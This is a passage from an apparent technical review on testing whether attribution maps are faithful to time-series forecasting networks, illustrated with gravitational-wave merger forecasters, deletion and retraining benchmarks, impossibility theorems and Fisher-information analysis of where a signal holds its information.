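The evidence from real data also comes from short windows. A day of hourly weather contains only one daily cycle. The inspiral in Tiki and colleagues' input contains about 36 wave cycles for an equal-mass pair without spin, and the same few parameters govern them all. Zhao and colleagues list larger inputs as future work, and they didn't test a signal in which almost every segment could replace the others.

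## Testing whether an attribution is faithful to the model

A map that highlights the late inspiral may look plausible to a physicist without being faithful to the network, which may not rely on that stretch at all. Checking is hard because nobody knows in advance which segments a trained forecaster uses. An analyst can still run several indirect tests, starting with the cheapest:

| Test | What a failure suggests | What a pass leaves open |
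|---|---|---|
| Model with known weights | The method or its code is wrong | Whether it works on a trained network |
| Planted dependence | The method misses something the network must use | Whether it copes with redundant segments |
| Randomised weights | The map mostly reflects the input or the architecture | Whether the trained network's map is correct |
| Deletion and insertion | The ranking is no better than a simple rule | Whether lost information caused the change |
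| Retrained seeds and small shifts | The finding is specific to one network or waveform | Whether the map is correct at all |

### A model with known weights

The analyst replaces the trained network with toy forecaster A, leaves the rest of the code unchanged, and compares the attribution map with the known answer. When the next sample is a crest, integrated gradients from zero should give 1.5 to $x(t)$, −0.5 to $x(t-1)$ and zero to every other sample. This comparison exposes reversed time axes, wrong signs and offsets of one step.

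So do mistakes in the algebra. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, derive integrated gradients for a linear model and get half the correct value, because they let the gradient grow from zero along the path when it is in fact constant. On A, the halved credits would add up to 0.5 instead of the forecast of 1. (Halving every credit preserves their order, so the slip doesn't affect comparisons of ranks.)

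### Data with a planted dependence

An analyst can test an attribution method on a trained network by building a known dependence into the data. For an inspiral, they could add a small bump of random height between −3000M and −2900M, scale the ringdown in the target by the same random amount, and retrain the network. The bump's height is independent of the masses and spins, so only that segment of the input predicts the scaling. If the retrained network scales the ringdown correctly, it must use the bump, and an attribution of the ringdown's energy should highlight that segment.

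The best-known benchmark of this kind uses classifiers. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 synthetic datasets with 50 variables and 50 time steps, and marked the class by adding or subtracting a constant in known cells. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks, and reported results for those with accuracy above 95%. Most attribution methods found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every variable there, whether or not it contained the signal. When the researchers rearranged the data into a single series, the attribution maps became accurate.

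That is mildly reassuring for Khan and colleagues' forecaster, which has one input signal. Tiki and colleagues' forecaster has two, so a map might highlight the right stretch of the inspiral but in the wrong polarisation. Ismail and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring time steps first and then variables. For gradients on a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another, though the maps were still poor.

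Part of the shortfall may come from the networks rather than the methods. Many cells in these datasets carry the same class signal, and a classifier can reach high accuracy without using all of them. A waveform analyst can reduce this ambiguity by adding two bumps that always have equal heights in training, then giving them different heights in the test. If the predicted ringdown changes only with the height of the early bump, the network uses that bump for these inputs, and the attribution should highlight it and not the other.

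### Randomised weights

An attribution map that describes what a network learned should change when the learned weights are erased. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on trained image classifiers by replacing the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed, so they could not have depended much on the training.

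For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomization fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison kept the signs, but stayed high for absolute values. The outline of a bird was still visible after random weights had replaced several blocks of the network. This happens because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shape remains visible in the map whatever the weights are.

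This matters even more for waves. Take a long cosine $x_j$ and two linear forecasters with unrelated random weights $u_j$ and $v_j$, drawn from a normal distribution. Their integrated gradients from zero are $x_ju_j$ and $x_jv_j$. The signed maps have zero correlation on average. But the logarithms of their absolute values share the term $\log|x_j|$, and their correlation is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x_j|)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x_j|)+\mathrm{Var}(\log|u_j|)}=\frac{\pi^2/12}{\pi^2/12+\pi^2/8}=0.4.$$

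Summing absolute values within segments makes the trained and randomised maps more similar, because both totals follow the wave's amplitude. For 100M segments of an equal-mass inspiral, sampled every 2M, the leading-order amplitude formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.75 between the maps of two forecasters that have nothing in common. A correlation of 0.75 between the trained and randomised maps is therefore a reason to suspect that both mainly trace the amplitude.

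The randomisation test needs a change when a forecaster takes its own predictions as input. Randomising the weights makes those predictions meaningless, so the attribution map changes because of the new inputs as well as the new weights. Giving both networks the same saved decoder inputs avoids this, but the comparison then covers only the direct influence of each time segment and leaves out its influence through earlier predictions.

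How the random weights are drawn may also matter. Adebayo and colleagues got identical results with normal and uniform distributions, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that outcomes depend on the randomisation technique. It seems sensible to try at least two techniques.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. The equivalent for a waveform forecaster is to pair each inspiral with another binary's merger and train on a set small enough to memorise. If the attribution map looks the same as it did with the correct pairs, it can't be evidence of a physical relation between the inspiral and the merger.

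### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test asks whether the segments that a map ranks highest really matter to the forecast:

1. Rank the segments by the size of their attribution.
2. Mask the top segment, run the forecaster again, and record how far the forecast moves from the intact one.
3. Mask the next segment as well, and continue until the whole window is masked.
4. Repeat with control orders that ignore the network.

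A deletion test masks segments in order of attributed importance, highest first, so a good ranking changes the forecast early. An insertion test starts from a fully masked window and restores segments in the same order, so a good ranking recovers the forecast for the unmasked window early.

The table shows a hypothetical deletion curve for an earthquake forecaster. Segment 1 is the oldest and segment 5 the newest. The S wave makes the amplitude largest in segment 3, followed by segments 4 and 5. Each entry is the change in the forecast divided by the change when all five segments are masked.

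| Order of deletion | 1 masked | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By attribution: 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Most recent first: 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Largest amplitude first: 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Random, averaged over all orders | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |

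The attribution beats random order by 0.25 but beats the most-recent-first order by only 0.03. If random order were the only control, the attribution would look very informative, even though almost all of its advantage comes from ranking recent input highly.

An inspiral's amplitude grows throughout the window, so deleting equal-length segments from most recent to oldest is the same as deleting them from largest amplitude to smallest. The two orders differ for single samples, because the amplitude order removes crests and troughs before zero crossings. For both segments and single samples, the random control should delete blocks of the same length as the attribution test does, because scattered gaps and one long gap disturb a network differently.

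The example assumes that each segment adds a fixed amount to the change. This isn't true of forecaster D, whose forecast changes only when a mask covers both its late segment and its early backup. The deletion curve is the same whichever segment is masked first, so the test can't distinguish a map that correctly credits the late segment from one that credits only the backup. Insertion doesn't help, because adding back either segment fully restores the forecast.

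### Deletion results for two forecasters

In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) applied both tests to a network modelled on WaveNet, a convolutional design first built for audio. The network forecasts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90. Across 30 randomly chosen series, the attribution order beat random order by 0.217 on deletion (p = 0.000029) and 0.271 on insertion (p = 0.0027). Both results stayed significant when Kechyn repeated the evaluation with five random draws of the reference data.

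These p-values are good evidence that the average gap is above zero, but much weaker evidence about any one forecast, because the standard deviation across series was 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps were roughly normally distributed, the ranking would do worse than random on nearly a fifth of series for deletion and over a quarter for insertion. Kechyn also warns against assuming that every series is explained equally well.

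The test also compares the ranking only with a random order, and in sales data, recent days could easily account for much of the gap between the two. The ranking seems to come from a gradient-based SHAP estimator, whereas the method Kechyn proposes restores named groups such as "recent trend" in a fixed order. The p-values therefore don't directly support the proposed method.

Li and colleagues compared lag-by-horizon maps on MOMENT, a general-purpose forecaster, using its latest 128 input steps and a forecast of 72. Their NVExplain method measures how far the network's internal summary of the window moves each time the window advances by one step. They replaced the top-ranked lags with the dataset mean and counted a horizon as a pass if the forecast changed enough, both relative to its own size and compared with deleting random and bottom-ranked lags. These are the percentages of horizons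 that passed:

| Dataset | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain, internal movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature (ETTh1) | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Illness | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

NVExplain does very well here, but its formula gives a reason to doubt what the scores mean. If $m_\tau$ is the size of the internal movement at step $\tau$, the score of lag $j$ at horizon $h$ is

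$$S(j,h)=\sum_{a=0}^{j-1} m_{t-1-a}\,e^{-a/s_h},$$

where $s_h$ sets how quickly older movements lose weight. No term in the sum is negative, so the score can never fall as $j$ rises. Apart from ties, the formula therefore ranks the lags by position, from one end of the window to the other, whatever network it is applied to. Counting $j$ back from the present would put the oldest lag first, but the published weather map concentrates on recent lags, so the code may number them the other way.

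If the code otherwise follows the formula, the method that beat TimeSHAP on three datasets and tied on the fourth ranked segments in a fixed order that ignores the network. Comparing it with a most-recent-first ranking would have shown this, and so would checking whether the ranking changed after randomising the weights. Li and colleagues also point out that their weather map is far smoother than TimeSHAP's, but we would expect a ranking by position to give a smooth map.

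### Why deletion scores can mislead

Computing a deletion curve, like applying a single mask, gives the model unfamiliar inputs, and the problem grows as more of the window is deleted. Once half the window is silent, the input looks nothing like an inspiral.

The score also depends on the fill, and methods that use the same fill as the test have an advantage. If an analyst attributes by zeroing one segment at a time and then tests by zeroing segments in ranked order, the top-ranked segment causes the largest first step by definition, so no other method can produce a larger one, however faithful it is. TempShap's results on real forecasters reversed when the test used a different fill, so an analyst should score every ranking with at least one fill that none of the compared methods used.

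An attribution map can be wrong even if accuracy falls steeply when its top-ranked cells are deleted. In the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, the methods with the steepest fall in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall in identifying the planted cells. Ismail and colleagues replaced the deleted cells with values from the original distribution, so unfamiliar replacement values are unlikely to explain this result.

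### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) deals with unfamiliar inputs by retraining. Its method, remove and retrain (ROAR), replaces the highest-ranked inputs in every training and test example with a fill value, trains new networks on the altered data, and measures their accuracy. The new networks learn that the fill is uninformative, so a drop in accuracy should mean that the replaced inputs held useful information.

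Replacing a random 90% of each image without retraining cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the altered images being unlike those the classifier was trained on. After retraining, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings on the three image datasets tested.

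Hooker and colleagues also tried a small artificial problem in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative. They ranked the uninformative inputs first and deleted inputs in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until the deletion reached the informative inputs.

However, the retrained networks aren't the one the analyst wants to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the score after retraining as indicating a dataset's key features more than it measures a particular model. Suppose a network works like forecaster B and a map correctly credits $x(t-11)$. After the analyst deletes that sample everywhere, a new network can learn forecaster A's rule, which uses the last two samples, and forecast perfectly. Remove and retrain would then rate the map as worthless even though it is correct.

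Noise-free inspirals are close to that extreme, because many segments may each be enough to determine the masses and spins. Accuracy could then stay high for every ranking until very little of the window remained. The gaps might also help the retrained network. For example, if crests are always deleted first, the position of the gaps reveals the phase. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the method also has a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

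Retraining also takes a lot of computation, even though the result describes the data rather than the original model. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks at each level of deletion. Training five networks at each of five levels for Khan and colleagues' model would take about 88 hours on 128 graphics processors for each attribution method tested.

### A second network as the judge

Training one extra network on partly masked inputs is a compromise that requires less computation. Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*, tested this approach on recommendation systems, which predict a user's next action from past ones. Although the task differs from forecasting, these networks also have to pick out the relevant parts of a long sequence.

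One study computed attributions on an ordinary network and tested them on a probe, a network of the same design trained with 5% of its inputs blanked at random. It grouped the past actions by attribution, masked one group at a time in the probe's input, and correlated each group's average attribution with the probability the probe predicted after masking. A correlation near −1 is good, because masking highly ranked actions should lower the probability most.

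On one dataset of short videos, attention tracing, which combines attention weights across layers, scored +0.930 on a standard transformer, meaning that masking the actions it ranked highest lowered the probability least. On a film dataset, it scored −0.951 with the same type of network. Integrated gradients scored below −0.9 in all three settings, but on a convolutional network, so those scores aren't directly comparable with attention tracing's. Gradient-weighted attention allows a fairer comparison because it was tested on the same transformer and video dataset where attention tracing scored +0.930, and it scored −0.825.

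An attention map can therefore mislead on one dataset and be right on another, so an analyst has to test it on the forecaster in question. But using a probe trained with missing segments weakens the test, because two networks can make the same predictions from different inputs. On inspirals, the probe would probably learn to manage without any particular segment, as SHAPformer was designed to do. Comparing the probe's unmasked forecasts with the original's can't rule out such a difference, because A and B also agree on every real signal.

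### Retrained seeds and small shifts

To check stability, the analyst trains the same forecaster several times from different random starting weights and compares the attribution maps. If the late inspiral stands out in only two of five networks, the analyst should specify which network a claim about "the model" refers to.

Attributions may disagree between seeds because the networks themselves differ, so disagreement doesn't mean that the method has failed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose that one training run produces A and another produces B. A faithful ranking puts $x(t)$ above $x(t-11)$ for A and below it for B. A stable ranking must be the same for both, so it is either wrong about one of them or leaves the two samples unranked, which makes it incomplete.

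Averaging attributions over many trained networks gives a steadier ranking of segments, but the average describes what such networks tend to do and may not match a particular one. Someone explaining one deployed forecaster would do better to report that network's own attribution map, along with the spread across networks trained from different seeds. Any sampling noise in the attribution method should be measured separately, by running the method repeatedly on the same network.

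A second check is to change the input slightly and compare the attribution maps. For a sales or earthquake forecaster, the analyst can start the window one step later and see whether the map moves by one step. This test is less well suited to Khan and colleagues' network, whose training windows all end at −100M, because shifting the wave by even one 2M sample puts the merger at a time absent from the training data. It is safer to keep the window fixed, change the orbital phase slightly, and compare the maps by segment, since single-sample maps have stripes that follow the wave.

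*On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023) examines gradient-based and perturbation-based maps and describes both as flawed in consistency and robustness. Even a perfectly stable map is weak evidence of faithfulness, because ranking segments from newest to oldest gives the same result for any seed or phase without using any information about the network.

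### Direct and mediated effects

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues that most attributions fail on time series for a deeper reason. In an autocorrelated series, an early value predicts a later one, so it can seem to influence a forecast that depends only on the later value. Suppose that

$$x_2=\delta x_1+\varepsilon,\qquad f_1=\beta x_2,\qquad f_2=\beta x_2+\gamma x_1,$$

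where ε is independent noise. Only $f_2$ uses $x_1$ directly. The marginal influence of $x_1$ is the average change in the expected forecast when we learn $x_1$ and nothing else:

$$\Phi_1=\mathbb{E}\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\,\big|.$$

If $M$ is the mean absolute deviation of $x_1$, this gives $|\beta\delta|M$ for $f_1$ and $|\beta\delta+\gamma|M$ for $f_2$. The first is above zero although $f_1$ ignores $x_1$, and the two are equal when $\gamma=-2\beta\delta$. No threshold on the score can then separate a direct effect from one that passes through $x_2$. (The mediation here happens in the data, unlike influence carried through a forecaster's own earlier predictions.)

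The derivation is correct for that score, but the paper extends it to Shapley methods in general, which its own experiments don't support. KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP correctly gave $x_1$ a score of 0.00 under $f_1$ and a positive score under $f_2$. They measure an interventional effect because they replace $x_1$ without adjusting $x_2$ to match. The criticism does apply to observational attribution, which can credit unused inputs. In the experiments, ShapTime and TS-MULE, two other time-series methods, also credited $x_1$ under $f_1$.

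The paper proposes a criterion called DAG-faithfulness, where a DAG is a directed graph without cycles. The graph has an arrow from an input to a predicted value if the input provides information about that prediction beyond what all the other inputs and predictions provide. An explanation passes if its own graph implies the same conditional independencies. To pass, a method must therefore give the same explanation for models that agree on all real data, and give zero attribution to an input that adds no information beyond the others.

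That is a reasonable criterion for a summary of noisy data, but it doesn't extend well to a single waveform forecast:

- The graph describes dependence averaged over a whole distribution of inputs. It doesn't give the contribution of a segment to one forecast.
- In a noise-free inspiral, the rest of the window determines every sample. No input adds anything beyond the others, so the graph has no arrows and the forecaster appears to use nothing.
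- The paper's noise-free example has the same problem. If $x_2=\delta x_1$ exactly, knowing $x_1$ fixes $x_2$, so its definition removes the arrow from $x_2$ as well, though the paper draws one.

The criterion also conflicts with the test that the paper recommends for real data. In that test, if an explanation shows no arrow from an input, changing only that input should not change the forecast. The earlier model $f_3$ adds to $f_1$ a term that is zero on all real data. Under the criterion, the explanation of $f_3$ must have no arrow from $x_1$, yet changing only $x_1$ changes the forecast.

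Methods closer to the criterion have so far made the opposite mistake. Under $f_2$, $x_1$ has a direct effect, but FIT and WinIT, which fill in missing values with a generative model, gave it a score of 0.00, and Dynamask gave it 0.01.

### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than guessing at how the prediction responds to changes near the actual input. Complete means that the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction. Linear means that an input with no interactions gets the credit it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The limit applies even when the code is correct and the data have no redundancy.

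A one-input example, with a reference of 0 and an input of 1, shows the difficulty. One model is $F(x)=x$. Another rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.5 at $x=0.75$, then falls in a straight line to 1 at $x=1$. Completeness requires an attribution of $F(1)-F(0)=1$ for both. Yet near $x=1$, a small increase in the input raises the first model's forecast and lowers the second's. An analyst who reads the attribution of +1 as "more of this input means a higher forecast" would be wrong about the second model.

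Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of a correct answer in each case, for the least favourable model. A user who ignores the attribution and guesses "falling" with probability $p$ gets $p$ on one and $1-p$ on the other, so they add up to 1. The theorem implies that using the attribution can't guarantee a higher sum.

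The theorem rules out a guarantee, so it covers the worst case, including models that bend sharply between the reference and the input. Training on smooth inspirals may not produce such models. However, the paper also reports failures on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. The theorem does not apply to linear forecasters such as A, and plain gradients still describe the effects of very small changes. The theorem also assumes that the reference lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A reference from a binary with slightly different spins might fall inside that range, in which case the theorem would not apply, but the attribution could still be unreliable.

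Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up the difference between the model's output and a reference output, so they shouldn't be expected to predict the effect of a small change to the input. But people commonly read them as if they did. Changing the early inspiral could still alter the forecast even if that segment gets zero credit, and a stronger signal there wouldn't necessarily raise the predicted peak even if the credit is positive.

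Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times. This is often the simplest option for a waveform forecaster. To find out whether a stronger late inspiral raises the predicted peak, the analyst can scale that stretch smoothly by −5% to 5% in eleven steps and plot the predicted peak at each step. This takes about 0.2 seconds per waveform on Tiki and colleagues' network.

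## Separating what the model uses from what the signal contains

Even a correct attribution map describes only one network. It does not show whether the early or the late inspiral contains more information about the merger, which is a property of the signal.

An attribution is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes, and plausible if it agrees with what an expert expects. A physicist would expect the next value of a smooth wave to follow from its current height and slope, which the last two samples supply. But toy forecaster B copies $x(t-11)$, so a map that credits the last two samples is plausible but wrong. The correct map credits $x(t-11)$, which would surprise the physicist.

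People often mistake an attribution for a fact about physics. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling* (2025), for example, applies a version of integrated gradients to an LSTM to infer hydrologic connectivity, the way water moves between parts of a watershed. That inference works only if the network has learned the real connections, which good forecasts don't guarantee.

The opposite mistake is to accept an attribution because it looks physical. Tiki and colleagues call their interpretability studies exploratory and warn that the architecture may explain some results, but they also note that many of the patterns fit known physics. That agreement makes the results more plausible, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful to the model, because a masking artefact that grows towards the merger would fit the same physics.

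*Temporal Functional Circuits* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by recording three things separately for each learned function inside a forecaster: which input lags drive the function, whether the model used it, and whether removing it changes the forecast. All three describe the model, so learning what the signal contains requires different experiments.

### Retraining on shorter inputs

An analyst can shorten the input window, train a new network and see whether it forecasts as well. Shi and colleagues did this with CBS-GPT because their attention maps put little weight on the early inspiral of massive binaries. Only the massive-binary models kept the same forecast length:

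| Source | Longer window | Shorter window | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive black-hole binaries | 4,000 points in, 200 out | 200 in, 200 out | 0.981 → 0.990 |
| Extreme mass-ratio inspirals | 4,000 in, 200 out | 800 in, 800 out | 0.912 → 0.807 |
| Galactic binaries | 4,000 in, 200 out | 1,600 in, 1,600 out | 0.991 → 0.992 |

For massive binaries, Shi and colleagues take the higher score as confirmation that the early inspiral contributes little to the forecast. The result shows that the last 200 points before the merger are enough for a good forecast, but the original network may still have used the other 3,800. As with retraining after removal, the new network may have learned a different rule.

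The improvement isn't good evidence that the early inspiral was a distraction either. CBS-GPT's training loss averages the error over every token after the first, including those in the input window. The 50 tokens after the merger make up about 5% of that average with the long window and about half with the short one. The retrained network may have done better only because more of its training loss came from the tokens it was tested on.

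The shorter window's length in units of M also depends on the binary's mass. Using it reduces the input from about 12,800M to 640M for the lightest pairs in the training set, and from about 400M to 20M for the heaviest. Shi and colleagues saw the clearest improvement above a million solar masses, where the short window covers at most about 200M. Because both windows end at the merger, the result provides little evidence about forecasters whose input stops at −100M.

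The fall in overlap for extreme mass-ratio inspirals is even harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues attribute it to short windows failing to capture complex waveforms, and the mean overlap did fall most for the more eccentric orbits, from 0.896 to 0.778. But the new model also forecast four times as many points and used tokens four times as long, so isolating the effect of the window would require an experiment that changes nothing else.

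If a new network forecasts well from a short window, that window must contain enough information. A poor forecast is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or training may have failed to extract it.

### Moving the start of the forecast

Khan and colleagues also trained models to forecast from −80M, −60M and −50M instead of −100M. A later start keeps the early inspiral in the input and adds signal near the merger, so these models can't show how much of the early inspiral a forecaster needs. Starting later also shortens the forecast, which leaves fewer steps for errors to build up.

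Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when they moved the start of the forecast back from −60M to −80M, and from −80M to −100M. This could mean that the segment between −100M and −60M contains valuable information, that it is hard to forecast, or that errors accumulate over the extra steps.

An analyst could separate these explanations by training models on every combination of several window starts (such as −5000M, −3000M and −1000M) and several window ends, then scoring them all on the same stretch from −50M onwards. Changing the start would show how much the older input adds, while changing the end would show the combined effect of newer input and a shorter forecast. Each combination needs several training runs to average out chance variation.

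### Look-back and shuffling tests on general forecasters

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) made window length a standard test in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* They trained forecasters on input windows of different lengths (called look-back windows in forecasting). Simple linear models usually improved with longer windows, while the errors of the transformers of the time mostly stayed level or rose. The linear models' improvement shows that the older input was useful and that the transformers failed to exploit it, so a flat error curve for a transformer doesn't mean that the older input is uninformative.

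Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the time steps in the input. This barely affected several transformers' exchange-rate forecasts but clearly worsened the linear model's. Shuffling would not harm a forecaster that mostly outputs something close to the window's average, because the average doesn't depend on order.

Shuffling can show that a network uses the order of its input, but not which part of the window it uses. A and B both fail on a shuffled cosine, although they use different samples. The 2026 experiments by Esmail and colleagues on window length and by Kim and Kim on shuffled chunks also don't show which segments a network uses.

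### Where a merger signal holds its information

For a noise-free inspiral, physics gives a fairly detailed account of what each part of the window contains. The early signal depends mainly on one combination of the two masses, the chirp mass:

$$\mathcal M=\frac{(m_1m_2)^{3/5}}{(m_1+m_2)^{1/5}},\qquad \frac{df}{dt}\propto \mathcal M^{5/3}f^{11/3}.$$

The second formula gives how fast the wave's frequency $f$ rises. Two binaries with the same chirp mass but different mass ratios therefore start out with nearly the same signal when we measure time in seconds.

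The forecasters of Khan et al. and Tiki et al. instead measure time in units of the total mass, so the chirp mass in those units depends only on the mass ratio. At −5000M, the leading-order formula gives a cycle of about 200M for equal masses and about 140M for a mass ratio of 8. The first cycle or two of the window therefore already contain strong information about the mass ratio.

Corrections to this simple picture grow with the orbital speed $v$, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. For an equal-mass pair without spin, $v$ rises from about 0.25 at −5000M to 0.41 at −100M. The mass ratio first has a separate effect in terms proportional to $v^2$, and the main effect of the spins appears at $v^3$. Since $v^3$ grows more than fourfold over the window, physicists expect spin to matter most near the merger.

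A small effect can still be informative when there is no noise. If both black holes have spins of 0.8 along the orbital axis, the main spin term raises the frequency at −5000M by about 6%. A non-spinning pair with a mass ratio of about 2.2 has almost the same frequency then, so a forecaster can't tell the two binaries apart from one early cycle. By −1000M, the spin effect has grown to about 11%, while the mass-ratio effect is still about 6%. A forecaster could separate them by comparing cycles from different parts of the window, or by measuring very accurately how the frequency changes within one part.

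The same formulas explain why the lighter black hole's spin had little effect on the losses that Tiki and colleagues measured by masking. At a mass ratio of 8, the heavier hole's spin is weighted about 11 times as heavily in the $v^3$ term as the lighter hole's. Any accurate forecaster should show this pattern, so we can't tell from it how this network makes its forecasts.

The mass and spin of the final black hole set the frequency and decay rate of each tone in the ringdown. They follow from the mass ratio and spins of the original black holes. How strongly each tone rings depends on how the merger happened. Two black holes of equal mass and no spin leave one with about 95% of their total mass $M$ and a spin of about 0.69. Its main tone repeats roughly every $11M$ and shrinks by a factor of $e$ in about $12M$.

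The decay also matters for Khan and colleagues' claim that attention moves to the early inspiral during the ringdown. About 60M after the peak, the wave from this example is below roughly 1% of its maximum. From then on, for about half of the 65 ringdown steps, a forecaster can do well by predicting values near zero, whatever the inspiral looks like. It would be better to interpret the attention weights for the loud part of the ringdown separately.

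### Fisher information as a yardstick

Fisher information measures how strongly a signal responds to a change in its parameters, relative to the noise. Suppose that each sample has independent noise of standard deviation σ. The information that segment $S$ contains about the parameters $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ is then

$$\Gamma^{(S)}_{ab}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t\in S}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial\theta_a}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial\theta_b},\qquad \Gamma=\sum_S\Gamma^{(S)}.$$

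For noise-free training data, we can choose any small σ, because it cancels when we compare segments.

The calculation doesn't involve a forecaster, but it does depend on what is already known about the waves. Suppose that we know when the merger happens and want to learn the chirp mass. A small change in chirp mass makes two waves drift out of step, so the information builds up away from the moment at which their phases agree. This table gives each segment's share of the information, from the leading-order formulas:

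| Stretch of input | Phases agree at merger | Phases agree at −5000M |
|---|---|---|
| −5000M to −4000M | 32% | 0.2% |
| −4000M to −3000M | 27% | 2% |
| −3000M to −2000M | 21% | 7% |
| −2000M to −1000M | 14% | 20% |
| −1000M to −200M | 6% | 53% |
| −200M to −120M | 0.2% | 13% |
| −120M to −100M | under 0.1% | 4% |

The convention for aligning the waveforms determines whether the early inspiral is the most informative part or almost irrelevant. Tiki and colleagues set what they call the initial binary phase to zero. If this puts their waveforms in phase near the start of the window, the last column applies, and the training set itself favors a network that depends on the late inspiral. Their masking result would then partly reflect how they prepared the data. Repeating the experiment on a network trained with random orbital phases would show how much.

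When a signal has several unknown parameters, an analyst can't simply rank segments by how informative each is alone, because segments can be far more informative together. For example, an analyst might estimate the frequency of a cosine, whose phase is also unknown, from two equally long segments with centres ten segment lengths apart. Together, the segments determine the frequency about 25 times as precisely as either does alone, provided that the number of cycles between them is unambiguous. Combining two independent measurements of equal quality would improve the precision by a factor of only 1.4.

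For a forecaster, the more useful quantity is how precisely a segment determines each predicted value. If $g_h$ lists the derivatives of the true signal at horizon $h$ with respect to the parameters, the smallest variance for an unbiased forecast from segment $S$ alone is approximately

$$V_{S,h}=g_h^{\top}\big(\Gamma^{(S)}\big)^{-1}g_h.$$

Calculating this for every segment and horizon gives a map with the same axes as a lag-by-horizon map, but it describes the signal instead of the network. The surrogate model that Tiki and colleagues used takes 151 milliseconds per waveform on one processor core. Raising and lowering each of their four parameters takes eight waveforms, or about 1.2 seconds per binary. The analyst should use a symmetric measure of the two masses, because swapping the labels of two equal, non-spinning black holes changes nothing, so the derivative with respect to the ordinary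 mass ratio is zero. Some short segments may not determine all four parameters. The matrix then has no reliable inverse, and the map should mark those segments as insufficient alone.

Comparing the two maps can suggest where to investigate. If the network depends heavily on a segment with little information, it may be using a quirk of the training data. If it doesn't use an informative segment, it may be getting the same information elsewhere, or its forecasts may have room to improve. The attribution can still be correct when the maps disagree, since B uses $x(t-11)$ even though more recent samples would be enough.

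### What detector noise changes

A forecaster can reduce its error on a noisy signal by using more of the input. If every sample of the toy cosine has independent noise of standard deviation σ, A's forecast has an error of 2σ, because its weights of √3 and −1 amplify the noise. B's error is σ, and a forecaster that averages the matching samples from four earlier cycles has an error of σ/2. All three are exact without noise, so training on noise-free data does little to favor the one that uses the longest stretch of input.

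Real detectors also have different amounts of noise at different frequencies, so the calculation weights the signal by frequency:

$$\Gamma_{ab}=4\,\mathrm{Re}\int \frac{\partial_a\tilde h^*(f)\,\partial_b\tilde h(f)}{S_n(f)}\,df,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the signal's Fourier transform and $S_n$ is the strength of the noise. An inspiral's frequency rises steadily, so each stretch of time corresponds roughly to a band of frequencies. For an equal-mass pair of 60 solar masses in total, the window from −5000M to −100M runs from about 17 to 74 Hz. For 20 solar masses, it runs from about 51 to 220 Hz. Ground-based detectors lose sensitivity quickly below about 20 Hz, so noise would bury much of the heavier pair's earliest signal but leave the lighter pair's largely intact.

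Total mass matters in noisy data, even though it only rescales time in the noise-free training sets. A ranking of segments from noise-free waveforms may therefore not apply to detector data, and a network retrained with noise may not keep the same attribution map.

### Rivers with known memory

Hydrologists have used attribution on models that forecast river flow for several years, and they know a good deal about how long water stays in a catchment, the area that drains into a river. Winter snow can take months to reach the river, while summer rain runs off or evaporates much sooner.

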